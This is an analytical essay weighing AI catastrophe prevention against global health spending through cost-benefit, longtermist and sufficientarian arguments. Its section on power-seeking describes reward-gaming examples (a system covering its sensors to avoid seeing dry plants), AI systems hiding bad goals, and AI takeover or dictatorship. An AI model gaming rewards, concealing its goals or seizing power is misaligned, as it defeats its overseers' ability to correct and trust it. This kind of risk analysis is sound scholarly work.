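A government does not have to accept longtermism to spend heavily on preventing catastrophe. Governments use standard cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth the cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) argue that the same method justifies far more catastrophe prevention than governments now pay for.

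The method starts with how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, preventing one expected death among them is worth $10 million. American agencies use a figure somewhat above that. With 340 million Americans and a 10% baseline risk, removing 1% of the risk (from 10% to 9.9%) prevents 340,000 deaths in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion. A $3 billion programme would be worth more than it cost even if it removed 0.0009% of the risk, about one-ninetieth of the reduction it needs to compete with GiveWell's charities.

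Shulman and Thornley prefer the cost-benefit argument in politics partly because strong longtermism demands too much. If the far future outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme hardship on its present citizens for a tiny gain in safety, and voters would not accept that. Cost-benefit analysis limits spending to what citizens will pay for their own safety.

That limit also excludes some measures that longtermists favour. A bunker that lets a few thousand people survive and rebuild civilisation could be very valuable for the far future, but it would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could spend as much on such projects as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

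Passing a cost-benefit test is not enough reason for a donor to choose one cause over another. A programme that saves American lives at $1 million each passes with benefits ten times its costs, but the same $1 million would save about 220 lives through a health programme abroad that saves a life for every $4,500. Many basic-needs programmes in rich countries would also pass. Cost-benefit analysis therefore gives a government good reason to spend more on preventing AI catastrophe, but only a weak reason to take that money from people who lack food or medicine.

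## Objections to the numbers behind the catastrophe case

The longtermist estimates multiply the size of the future by the chance of a catastrophe and by the share of that risk that money can remove. Critics have challenged all three inputs, and some also reject multiplying them.

### When higher risk makes prevention less valuable

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, for people who count the far future, a higher risk of extinction often does not make preventing it more important. If risk is high now and stays high, humanity will probably die out before long anyway, so surviving this century saves less of the future.

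Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth $v$ and carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

$$v + (1-r)v + (1-r)^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% a century, that is $5v$. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by $fr$, so the gain is

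$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it would gain only $v$, the value of one century of human life.

This greatly changes Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI. They assumed that $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which works out at $1 a life even on their lowest estimate of the future population. With ten billion lives a century and a constant risk of 20%, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives, so the $1 billion saves 500,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each. That is still half of what they thought bednets cost per life, so Thorstad's model does not by itself put bednets first, but a modest error in any other input could reverse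 the order.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, perhaps because more people will be alive. If a century's value grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth $4.5v$ when the risk is 20% and almost $50{,}000v$ when it is 0.2%. This growth therefore strengthens the longtermist case mainly for people who think the risk is low.

### The time of perils

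Many people who think the risk is high now expect it to fall. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity faces a few dangerous centuries, and if it survives them, the risk drops to a very low level. If the danger lasts $N$ centuries and the later risk is $q$, the gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-q)}{q}$$

The first part is the extra value during the dangerous centuries and is never more than $v$. The second is the added chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. For example, a 10% cut in a 20% risk adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. If one more dangerous century follows, 80% of that increase, or 1.6 points, remains. With a later risk of 0.1% a century, a safe future is worth $999v$, so the gain is about $16v$. The table gives the value of the same 10% cut in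 other cases.

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 0.1v |

Prevention is therefore worth far more than $fv$ only if the risk soon falls to a much lower level. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

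One reason to expect risk to fall is that humanity may grow wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped and Toby Ord has argued. Thorstad replies that the improvements they describe are too small, because getting from 20% to 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold fall in risk. If countries cooperated perfectly, each would care about everyone's safety and not just its own citizens', but for a country with 5% of the world's people, that would make safety at most 20 times as important.

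The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. However, in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but the same people usually complain that societies spend far too little.

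Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the coming century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A superintelligent AI that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars too.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself ends the danger. A well-controlled superintelligent system might prevent engineered pandemics and wars for as long as it lasted. Getting AI right would then be worth vastly more than one century. But a single power able to stop every other threat could also oppress everyone permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

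Longtermists can also reply that they do not need to be confident in the hypothesis. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in ten million after two centuries. The 10% cut is worth about $0.1v$ in the first case and $160{,}000v$ in the second, for an average of about $1{,}600v$. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts expected value, and it means Thorstad's result should persuade only someone nearly certain that risk will stay high. But the case then depends on a guessed probability for a very optimistic future, and no evidence could settle whether that probability should be 1% or one in a million.

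### Cumulative risk, background risk and population

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad looks at how published estimates became so large.

Some people confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in one century. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support $10^{16}$ future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. That assumes the cut gives humanity an extra 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. But for humanity to have even that small a chance, the risk in each century must be no more than about two in a million. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century, and people alive today have little control over the risk in the year 50,000. Bostrom's arithmetic does work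 if later centuries will be safe anyway, so the strength of this objection depends on how strong the reasons are for doubting the time of perils hypothesis.

Other estimates leave out background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% and humanity would otherwise last a million years. At their highest estimate of that risk, 2% a century, the cost was about 13 cents. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% a century from all causes, which raises the cost to $50. If the money lowers the biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

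Background risk weakens the case for AI safety less than it weakens the case for preventing biological catastrophe. In the constant-risk model, removing a fraction $f$ of one danger gains $fv$ multiplied by that danger's share of the total risk. Biological catastrophe's share is a tenth in Thorstad's example. Ord estimates the risk at 10% from AI and 1 in 6 from all sources, so AI's share is 60%, and background risk removes only 40% of the gain.

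The third problem is that estimates of the future population usually assume people will fill whatever space is available. But fertility has fallen to about 2.3 children per woman worldwide, and to 1.1 in South Korea. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the global rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

If there are 30 billion future people and 8 billion living ones, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of AI safety spending would save 380,000 lives in expectation, at about $2,600 each. AI safety's lead over bednets shrinks from enormous to small, as it does under constant risk.

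Projections of births over many centuries are very uncertain. Groups that still have large families could come to make up most of the population, though Thorstad notes that fertility is falling quickly even among them and that children do not always share their parents' norms. Appealing to conscious AIs is a better reply, because their numbers would not depend on how many children people want. Thorstad accepts that AIs designed to value expansion may be far more likely than people to fill much of the available space. But a longtermist who relies on this reply is no longer mainly trying to protect future humans, and has to defend the claim that such AIs would be conscious and live good lives.

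### Smaller disasters might also have permanent effects

Longtermists usually give extinction special importance because they assume humanity could recover from anything less. Alexandrie and Eden test that assumption with standard economic models of population in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. They accept that every good life counts equally whenever it occurs and that most lives will be in the far future.

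It also assumes that governments care mainly about living people and have already divided their prevention budget efficiently. Under these assumptions, the last dollar spent against each danger does equal good for the living, so a longtermist with a little extra money does the most good by targeting the danger whose losses last longest. Alexandrie and Eden measure how lasting the losses are by dividing the percentage of all current and future lives lost by the percentage of the present population lost. Extinction scores exactly 1 because it removes 100% of both. A disaster that kills half the population but allows a full recovery scores close to 0.

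Whether humanity recovers depends on how many children the survivors have:

- If land and other natural resources limit the population, survivors have more of them each, can afford larger families, and eventually restore the old numbers. Extinction prevention then beats preventing smaller disasters, although permanently adding to the stock of resources could do as much good.
- If social norms decide family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. After a disaster that kills half the population, every later generation is half as large as it would have been, so the score is 1.
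- If parents weigh income against time, a labour shortage has two effects. Higher wages make children more affordable but also make time away from work more costly. With standard parameter values, the population partly recovers from losses below 13%, and larger losses grow over the generations.

A nuclear war might kill half the population and destroy half of all factories and machines. Each survivor would have the same equipment and wage as before, and so would have no economic reason to have more or fewer children. By this measure, preventing such a war would be as valuable as preventing extinction.

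The same reasoning can support helping the poor. Alexandrie and Eden imagine saving someone's life with a $5,000 bednet programme and giving their region $40,000 of capital, the world average per person. If that permanently raises the population by one part in 8 billion, and the expected future holds $10^{24}$ people, then each $100 spent adds 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for preventing pandemics was 200 million lives per $100.

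Their estimate for AI safety was one trillion lives per $100, so even this very favourable calculation still leaves AI safety ahead by a factor of nearly four. The calculation also depends on one economic model of family size staying true indefinitely, and Alexandrie and Eden caution against taking the result literally. Their assumption about budgets is doubtful for AI in particular. If governments spend less on AI risk than even the interests of their living citizens justify, an extra dollar there could do far more than the score indicates. Their finding better supports preventing wars and pandemics that leave survivors than ranking poverty above AI.

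### Would an AI try to take power?

A low enough chance of AI catastrophe would undermine the case for prevention under any model of the future. One of the two main arguments for a high chance starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. An AI whose goal is to cure cancer or make money can achieve more if it controls more resources and nobody can switch it off. If companies build very capable systems whose goals are slightly wrong, those systems may therefore try to take control from people.

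Thorstad (2026) accepts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power is useful for most goals but denies that this makes a takeover likely. Money is useful for most human goals too, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument for a takeover holds only if an AI cares so little about people that it would disempower all of humanity to get what it wants.

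Some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so it could not see them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, went on collecting keys when it no longer needed them. Thorstad argues that such mistakes are typical of simple systems with narrow training and that language models understand far more about what people want. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can answer a question correctly and still behave badly when pursuing a goal over a long task.

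Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple example, an AI can either shut down for good or enter a room with 99 places where it could stay. If rewards are assigned to the 100 outcomes at random, shutting down is the best outcome in only 1% of cases. Staying on is therefore better for most possible goals. But developers do not choose goals at random. Similarly, there are far more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but that does not make most people likely to harm her.

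Critics can reply that training gives developers only rough control over a system's goals, and that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. Thorstad agrees that some errors will escape detection but says that no known example comes close to a desire to disempower humanity. The paper gives good reason to doubt that a takeover is the natural result of building capable AI, but much less reason to put the chance near zero. Some catastrophes also do not require an AI with goals of its own, such as a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI.

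How much doubt it would take to change the priority depends on what AI safety is compared with. For someone who counts only people alive today and thinks $3 billion would remove 1% of the risk, AI safety saves more lives in expectation than a health programme that spends $4,500 per life saved, as long as the risk is above about 0.8%. A reader who started at 5% and halved it after reading Thorstad would still put AI safety first, but one who lowered it to 0.5% would not.

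### Can anyone tell which projects reduce the risk?

A project meant to make people safer can put them in more danger. Ord thinks research on deflecting asteroids may be a bad idea, because someone could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth, and that is probably a greater danger than a natural impact. AI safety work carries a similar risk. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions better also makes them easier to sell, and the extra revenue could pay for more dangerous systems sooner.

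Even a moderate chance of backfiring can greatly raise a project's cost per life saved. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only 20% of what it would be if the project were certain to help, so the cost per life saved is five times as high. If the chances are even, the expected reduction is zero.

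Longtermists have often cited extinction prevention in response to the worry that no one can predict the distant effects of their actions. They argue that we can identify threats to survival today, even if we may not know what life will be like in a million years. Thorstad replies that if experts overlooked background risk and population trends, they have probably overlooked other things that matter as much. That is a reason to distrust precise estimates, but it does not show that they are too high, since including the missing factors could raise them.

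A longtermist can add that aid also has unpredictable distant effects, since saving a child from malaria changes who is born for the rest of history. This is a fair objection to someone who counts effects on the far future and claims to know that aid makes them better. It doesn't apply to someone who supports bednets because of the children they save now, since trials have measured that benefit.

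### Aversion to risk

A 50% chance of 100 has a higher expected value than a certain 49, but many reasonable people would take the 49. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks what happens to the longtermist argument if morality allows or requires this kind of caution.

Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives bad outcomes extra weight. An outcome's weight is the probability of doing at least that well, raised to a power $k$, minus the probability of doing better, raised to the same power. With $k = 1$, the weight is the outcome's probability. With $k = 1.5$, a 50% chance of 100 (and otherwise nothing) is worth about 35. The table shows the probabilities Pettigrew assumes for four possible futures, which are valued in years of excellent life, and the resulting weights when $k = 1.5$.

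| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or shorter and happy | $10^{11}$ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | $10^4$ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Preventing extinction makes both the happy future and the miserable one more likely. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the miserable one gets almost five times the weight. In expected value, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 gains about a billion years of excellent life. With $k = 1.5$, however, the same reduction makes things worse, and a donor should instead pay to bring about a painless end to humanity.

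Pettigrew stays neutral on whether to accept this conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it. Most people would reject an assumption, and the result is quite fragile. With $k = 1.5$, preventing extinction is again the better choice if the miserable future is ten times less likely than Pettigrew assumes, or if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. Longtermists can also fund work to make the future better as well as longer, for instance by preventing a permanent dictatorship. That makes the worst outcome less likely, which a cautious person should value highly. Pettigrew's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to preventing extinction regardless of the consequences than to AI safety as a whole.

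### What is left if only living people count

Thorstad's models of the far future hardly affect the case for preventing catastrophe to protect people now alive. That case does not depend on whether later centuries are safe, how many children people have, or whether a population recovers. Background risk matters slightly, because some of the people saved from AI might die in another catastrophe. High risk now makes prevention more valuable. *High risk, low reward* itself exempts projects whose benefits to living people are enough to justify them.

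Pettigrew's kind of risk aversion strengthens this case, because everyone's death is the worst outcome for living people and no miserable far future has to be weighed against it. With $k = 1.5$ and a 10% risk of extinction, lowering the risk counts for about 40% more than it does in expected value. A donor who is afraid of achieving nothing would reach the opposite conclusion, because bednets almost certainly save someone, while AI safety work will probably not affect whether a catastrophe happens.

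Doubts about the level of AI risk and about which projects work weaken the case based on people alive today as much as the longtermist case, but only the longtermist case includes an enormous future population to offset them. The estimate of about $360 per life saved assumes a 10% risk. If the risk is 2%, the cost rises to $1,800. If the work also has a 40% chance of backfiring, the cost rises to $9,000, twice that of saving a life through a good health programme.

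A donor who accepts those figures should give to global health. A government could still fund the AI work, because the programme would pass the cost-benefit test that Shulman and Thornley recommend. On the same pessimistic figures, the $3 billion programme would prevent about 13,600 American deaths in expectation. If preventing each death is valued at $10 million, the benefit is about 45 times the cost.

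## Giving priority to people who lack enough

Adding up lives or years saved treats a gain as equally valuable whoever receives it. Many people think a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is hungry, ill or destitute. Sufficientarianism, a view based on that thought, holds that justice is first about everyone having enough, with priority for those below a threshold. A sufficientarian could put basic needs first, as the view seems to favor, or put preventing catastrophe first, because anyone whom a catastrophe kills or ruins also ends up without enough.

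### Ways of putting enough first

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its best-known statement in 1987, arguing that what matters morally is "that each should have enough", not that everyone has the same. Frankfurt was writing about money, and thought a person has enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than they have. *Enough is too much* (Knight, 2021) describes later versions with other thresholds. Roger Crisp sets the threshold at the point below which a person's situation calls for compassion. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, including bodily health and a life of normal length, and requires enough of each.

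Sufficientarians also disagree about what to do when not everyone can have enough. On a headcount view, we should maximise the number of people at or above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and an aid agency can lift either one person from 9 to 10 or a hundred people from 1 to 9. The agency should then help the one person. A government that wants to report fewer people below the World Bank's poverty line of $3.00 a day has the same incentive to help those on $2.90 and neglect those on $1.

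A shortfall-minimising view adds up how far each person is below the threshold. The agency can remove 1 unit of shortfall by helping the one person or 800 by helping the hundred, so on this view it should help the hundred. A weighted view gives shortfalls extra importance, but a large enough benefit to people who already have enough can outweigh them.

Zameska defends giving lexical priority to getting people over the threshold, using an example from Yitzhak Benbaji. A disease is about to kill 100,000 young people. One medicine would cure a single patient, and another would give every patient one very pleasant day. If the pleasant days add up to more wellbeing than the one cure, a view that adds up benefits favours the pleasant days, even if it gives extra weight to the worse off. Zameska's view favours the cure, because only the cure gives someone a good enough life.

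Richard Arneson pointed out that the same rule has an ugly consequence. If millions of people lived in conditions like those of a concentration camp, and we could raise them almost to the threshold but not over it, the rule would require us to leave them there if we could instead give a tiny benefit to one person just below the threshold. Zameska accepts this, arguing that every theory has some implausible results in extreme cases. But it is a serious problem for a theory whose appeal comes from concern for the badly off, and a good reason to prefer minimising shortfalls.

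### How prioritarianism differs

Prioritarians also think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they don't use a threshold. One simple prioritarian formula adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing. Raising someone from 4 to 9 then adds 1 to the total, and so does raising someone from 100 to 121, so a gain of 5 units for the worse-off person counts as much as a gain of 21 for the better-off person.

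The extra weight fades gradually and benefits always count for something, so enough small gains to rich people can outweigh a large gain to a poor one. By contrast, if the threshold is 10, a shortfall-minimiser gives no weight to raising people from 100 to 121, however many of them gain.

Crisp thinks there is a level above which priority for the worse off makes no sense. In his example, fine wine can go either to ten rich people or to 10,000 even richer ones, and he finds it absurd to favour the ten because they are slightly worse off. Knight replies that the example is misleading because people with that much money may be equally well off in the sense that matters, and few readers think any of them deserve more.

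### Where to draw the line, and what matters above it

Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. Someone living on $2.99 a day is hardly worse off than someone on $3.01, so it seems odd that only one of them has a special claim to help.

Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, replies that a blurred boundary can still separate two different things. Day differs from night, although no exact moment divides them. Governments can choose a line by a fair democratic procedure, leave it open to challenge, and treat unclear cases as below it. For Timmer, a threshold is justified if the most plausible account of what people owe each other needs one, even if it isn't a fact about human nature that researchers could discover.

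This defence of thresholds works well for ration programmes, where officials have to draw a line. It helps less in choosing between global causes, because no democratic procedure has set a worldwide threshold. Moving the poverty line from $3.00 to $8.30 a day more than quadruples the number of people below it.

Another common objection is that sufficientarians ignore unfairness among people who have enough. Paula Casal imagines a hospital where every patient already has good food and treatment. It receives a huge donation, and the administrators spend it on luxuries for a few arbitrarily chosen patients. If nothing above the threshold matters, the other patients have no grounds to object.

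Liam Shields avoids this problem by holding that our reasons to benefit people change, but do not disappear, once those people have enough. A sufficientarian can then favour equal shares of the donation while still putting hungry people first. Timmer likewise argues that only some versions of sufficientarianism involve indifference above the threshold, and that sufficientarians can drop it. The objection has little bearing on the choice between preventing hunger and preventing catastrophe, because victims of both are below the threshold.

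### Is strict priority too strict?

Most sufficientarians give shortfalls lexical priority over everything else. Knight argues that this priority is excessive even if the threshold is real, and gives four cases in which having enough means having 100 units.

| What strict priority ignores | Better option, according to Knight | Option with strict priority |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
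| Number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility | Hard workers at 200, idlers at 99 | Hard workers at 100, idlers at 200 |
| Fairness above the threshold | Two people at 200, one at 99 | One person at 300, two at 100 |

In the second case, the group at 200 could contain billions of people, and a strict sufficientarian would still halve their wellbeing to give one person a single unit. Crisp tries to avoid such results by giving absolute priority only to nontrivial benefits. But then a tiny increase in a benefit could take it from having almost no weight to outweighing everything above the threshold.

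Robert Huseby defends giving absolute priority to people who lack enough because it stops many people's minor disappointments from outweighing one person's lasting agony. Timmer notes that sufficientarians can reject absolute priority, and that other theories also face the problem it raises. John Rawls, for example, gave basic liberties lexical priority over equal opportunity.

Knight suggests a weighted view instead. In the first case, the better-off person loses 100 units above the threshold so that the other can gain one below it. The gain outweighs the loss only if a unit below the threshold counts more than 100 times as much as one above. The view's answers therefore depend on the weights, and nobody has found a principled way to choose them. Even so, it is more believable than a rule under which no benefit above the threshold, however large, could outweigh one below it.

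### Adding risk

Most writing on sufficientarianism assumes that we know what our choices will lead to. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, extend it to risky choices. Their approach is ex post, meaning that it looks at how people fare in each possible outcome. One version adds up the shortfalls in each outcome, multiplies each total by the outcome's probability, and seeks the lowest sum. In its simplest form, that sum is

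$$\text{expected shortfall} = \sum_s p_s \sum_i \max(\theta - u_{is},\, 0)$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of outcome $s$, $u_{is}$ is person $i$'s wellbeing in that outcome, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Wellbeing above the threshold doesn't count, except to break ties in their main version.

Suppose 1,000 people live in a society where the threshold is 10. Of these, 990 are at 20 and ten are at 4. There is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would put everyone at 0. If it doesn't happen, the ten are each 6 units short, for a total of 60. If it does, all 1,000 are 10 units short, for a total of 10,000. The expected shortfall is

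$$0.99 \times 60 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 159.4$$

The table shows what the society could achieve with projects that each cost the same.

| Project | Expected shortfall afterwards | Shortfall averted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lift the ten people to 10 | 100 | 59.4 |
| Remove the risk of catastrophe | 60 | 99.4 |
| Cut the risk by a tenth, to 0.9% | 149.46 | 9.94 |

Eliminating the risk of catastrophe does more good than lifting the ten to the point where they have enough, even though only the ten lack enough today. Cutting the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, does much less good than lifting them. The two options do equal good when prevention cuts the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, from 1% to 0.4%.

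Other rules put the tie elsewhere:

| Rule | Cut in risk that does as much good as lifting the ten |
|---|---:|
| Prioritarian, adding square roots of wellbeing | 0.26 percentage points |
| Adding up everyone's wellbeing | 0.30 |
| Minimising shortfalls | 0.60 |
| Headcount | 1.00 |

Minimising shortfalls requires twice as large a cut in risk as adding up wellbeing does, because it ignores the 990's fall from 20 to 10 in the catastrophe and counts only their fall from 10 to 0. A headcount view favours prevention even less. It treats a person at 4 and a person at 0 as equally deprived, so eliminating the risk is only as good as lifting the ten. Prioritarianism favours prevention more, because it gives the most weight to losses at the very bottom.

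The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of theory. With a threshold of 5, most of the benefit to the ten comes after they have enough, and prevention has to cut the risk by only 0.20 percentage points. With a threshold of 20, it has to cut the risk by 0.30 points, the same as when we add up everyone's wellbeing.

### Risking catastrophe for the sake of luxuries

Strict priority also affects whether a society should accept dangerous technology. Suppose a new AI system would raise the 990 from 20 to 200 but add one in a million to the chance of catastrophe. The expected shortfall would rise by about 0.01 units. A strict sufficientarian would have to reject the system, because no gain above the threshold can make up for a larger expected shortfall.

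If the system would also raise one of the ten people from 4 to 5, it would prevent 0.99 units of shortfall. The society could then accept an extra risk of up to about one in 10,000. On this view, making comfortable people richer cannot justify a company's endangering everyone, but relieving severe need might.

Strict priority can override everyone's preferences. Suppose everyone can either stay at 10 for certain or take a gamble with a 99.9% chance of putting everyone at 100 and a 0.1% chance of putting everyone at 9. Most people would take the gamble, but strict priority forbids it. Adler and colleagues prove that any view with such priority must sometimes reject a risk that everyone shares equally, even though it raises everyone's expected wellbeing. Applied consistently, the rule would also forbid driving for pleasure, because it occasionally leaves someone dead or destitute. A weighted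 view allows such risks and can still require a very large benefit to justify a small chance of catastrophe.

### Judging by prospects instead

An ex ante approach judges a choice by each person's prospects beforehand. In the society of 1,000, each of the 990 has an expected wellbeing of 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, well above the threshold of 10, so an ex ante sufficientarian sees no shortfall among them. The other ten each have an expected wellbeing of 3.96, a total shortfall of 60.4.

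Lifting the ten raises their expected wellbeing from 3.96 to 9.9 and averts 59.4 units of shortfall. Preventing the catastrophe entirely raises it only to 4 and averts 0.4 units, so lifting the ten easily takes priority.

The same reasoning would also give no priority to many people whom AI may push into need, so it is a weaker argument for basic needs than it looks. Suppose 1,000 call-centre workers each have a wellbeing of 20 and a separate 1% chance of falling to 0. Each has an expected wellbeing of 19.8, so an ex ante sufficientarian sees no problem, although about ten will probably end up destitute. Ex ante sufficientarians favour people who are already deprived over people who might become so, whether the danger is a layoff or a global catastrophe.

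On the ex post approach, the call-centre workers' shortfall counts exactly as much as a 1% chance that all 1,000 fall together, because both give an expected shortfall of 100 units. Adler and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Ann and Bob, and a fair coin. It makes no difference whether both do well on heads and badly on tails, or one does well on heads and the other on tails.

A sufficientarian who accepts this gives a catastrophe no extra weight for striking everyone at once, unless the simultaneity would also cause further deprivation later. The ex post approach is still better for someone worried about basic needs, because it counts the people who will fall into need even when nobody can yet identify them.

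### What future people are owed

A policy that leaves later generations in poverty seems to harm them. But the policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. A person born into that poverty might never have existed under another policy, so the policy hasn't made that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

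In *Enough for the Future*, Meyer and Roser respond with a different idea of harm. On their view, an act can harm someone by causing that person's life to fall below a threshold, even if the person would not have existed without the act. Future people can then have a claim to a decent life, whoever they turn out to be. Meyer and Roser still use the ordinary idea of harm where it works.

Their approach doesn't require us to create the best-off people possible. Suppose a woman has an illness that would give a child conceived now a slight disability, and three months of treatment would prevent it. If she conceives now, she doesn't harm the child she has, as long as its life is above the threshold, though she may still have other reasons to wait.

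Meyer and Roser find prioritarianism plausible among people alive at the same time but too demanding across generations. If the future population is large enough, prioritarianism could require enormous sacrifices today for a trivial gain to each future person, much as in the longtermist calculations. A strict sufficientarian can refuse to push living people into poverty to make well-off descendants slightly better off.

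However, the threshold doesn't give people today priority over future people who would also lack enough. On the strict view that Meyer and Roser define, helping people below the threshold matters more when there are more of them. Helping a hundred hungry people in the next century would therefore matter more than helping ten equally hungry people today, if we were equally able to help both groups. The best reason to help today's ten first is that we know they exist and what they need.

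In *Satisfying Future People's Basic Needs*, Schuppert argues that we can't guarantee future people a decent life, but we can make it extremely likely that they will be able to meet their needs. Unlimited nutritious porridge would keep them alive, but a decent life also requires autonomy and some choice of how to live. We can't predict which goods they will use, so we should leave them a wide range of options, probably more than they turn out to need. Schuppert calls the result "quasi-sufficientarian". This duty could be expensive and compete with helping people who are poor now.

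Including autonomy also means that people under a permanent dictatorship, whether run by humans or AI, would lack enough even if they were well fed. If a million people lived after our society of 1,000 and such a dictatorship kept them all at 4, their total shortfall would be 6 million units, 600 times the shortfall from killing the present population. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of such a dictatorship would add 600 units of expected shortfall, ten times what the society could avert by lifting the ten. Sufficientarians can therefore have a strong reason to protect the far future, but mainly to prevent lasting misery.

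### Is early death a shortfall?

The worked example puts a dead person at 0, the same as someone living in the worst deprivation, and a sufficientarian has to justify that. If the view were only about how people are doing at each moment, a painless death would create no shortfall, because the dead have no moments below the threshold, and killing a hungry person would even remove a shortfall. Any acceptable version of sufficientarianism has to count early death as a way of not having enough.

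Nussbaum's list includes a life of normal length, so dying early directly counts as lacking enough. Adler and colleagues instead interpret wellbeing as covering a whole life. On that reading, a child who dies at three has had far too little, but someone who dies at 70 may already have had enough.

The whole-life reading weakens the case for preventing catastrophe relative to saving children. If enough means 50 good years, a child who dies of malaria at three is 47 years short. If people's ages were spread evenly from 0 to 80, a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave them about 16 years short on average, since three in eight would already have passed 50. At the optimistic estimate of $360 per life saved from an AI catastrophe and $4,500 per life saved by a health programme, averting a year of shortfall would cost about $23 through AI safety and $96 through health care. AI safety is still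 cheaper, but by a factor of about four, compared with about eight when every remaining year of life counts.

### A world with nobody left to be deprived

The formula that Adler and colleagues use assumes a fixed population, so it doesn't cover people who might never be born. Extending it to them is difficult because extinction would prevent all future deprivation, which seems to count in its favour if only minimising shortfalls matters. Zameska holds that adding people below the threshold always makes things worse. This avoids the conclusion that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, happy one, but it also makes it hard for any populated world to rank above an empty one.

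Suppose a million people will live after the present 1,000 if there is no catastrophe, and 1% of them will be at 4. Their total shortfall will be 60,000 units. A catastrophe that killed the present population would prevent that shortfall and add only 9,940 units among people now alive, so someone who wants to minimise total shortfall should welcome it. With the same 1% in need, extinction produces the smaller shortfall once the future would hold more than about 166,000 people. If extinction came about because everyone peacefully stopped having children, and the living did not suffer for it, the prospect of a single deprived person in the future would be enough to make extinction preferable.

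One reply is that nobody benefits from never existing. Meyer and Roser, following David Heyd, argue that non-existence can have no value for a person. Preventing future deprivation through extinction would then benefit no one, so a sufficientarian can refuse to weigh it against the lives of people a catastrophe would kill. This is probably the best reply within sufficientarianism, and it makes a violent extinction clearly wrong.

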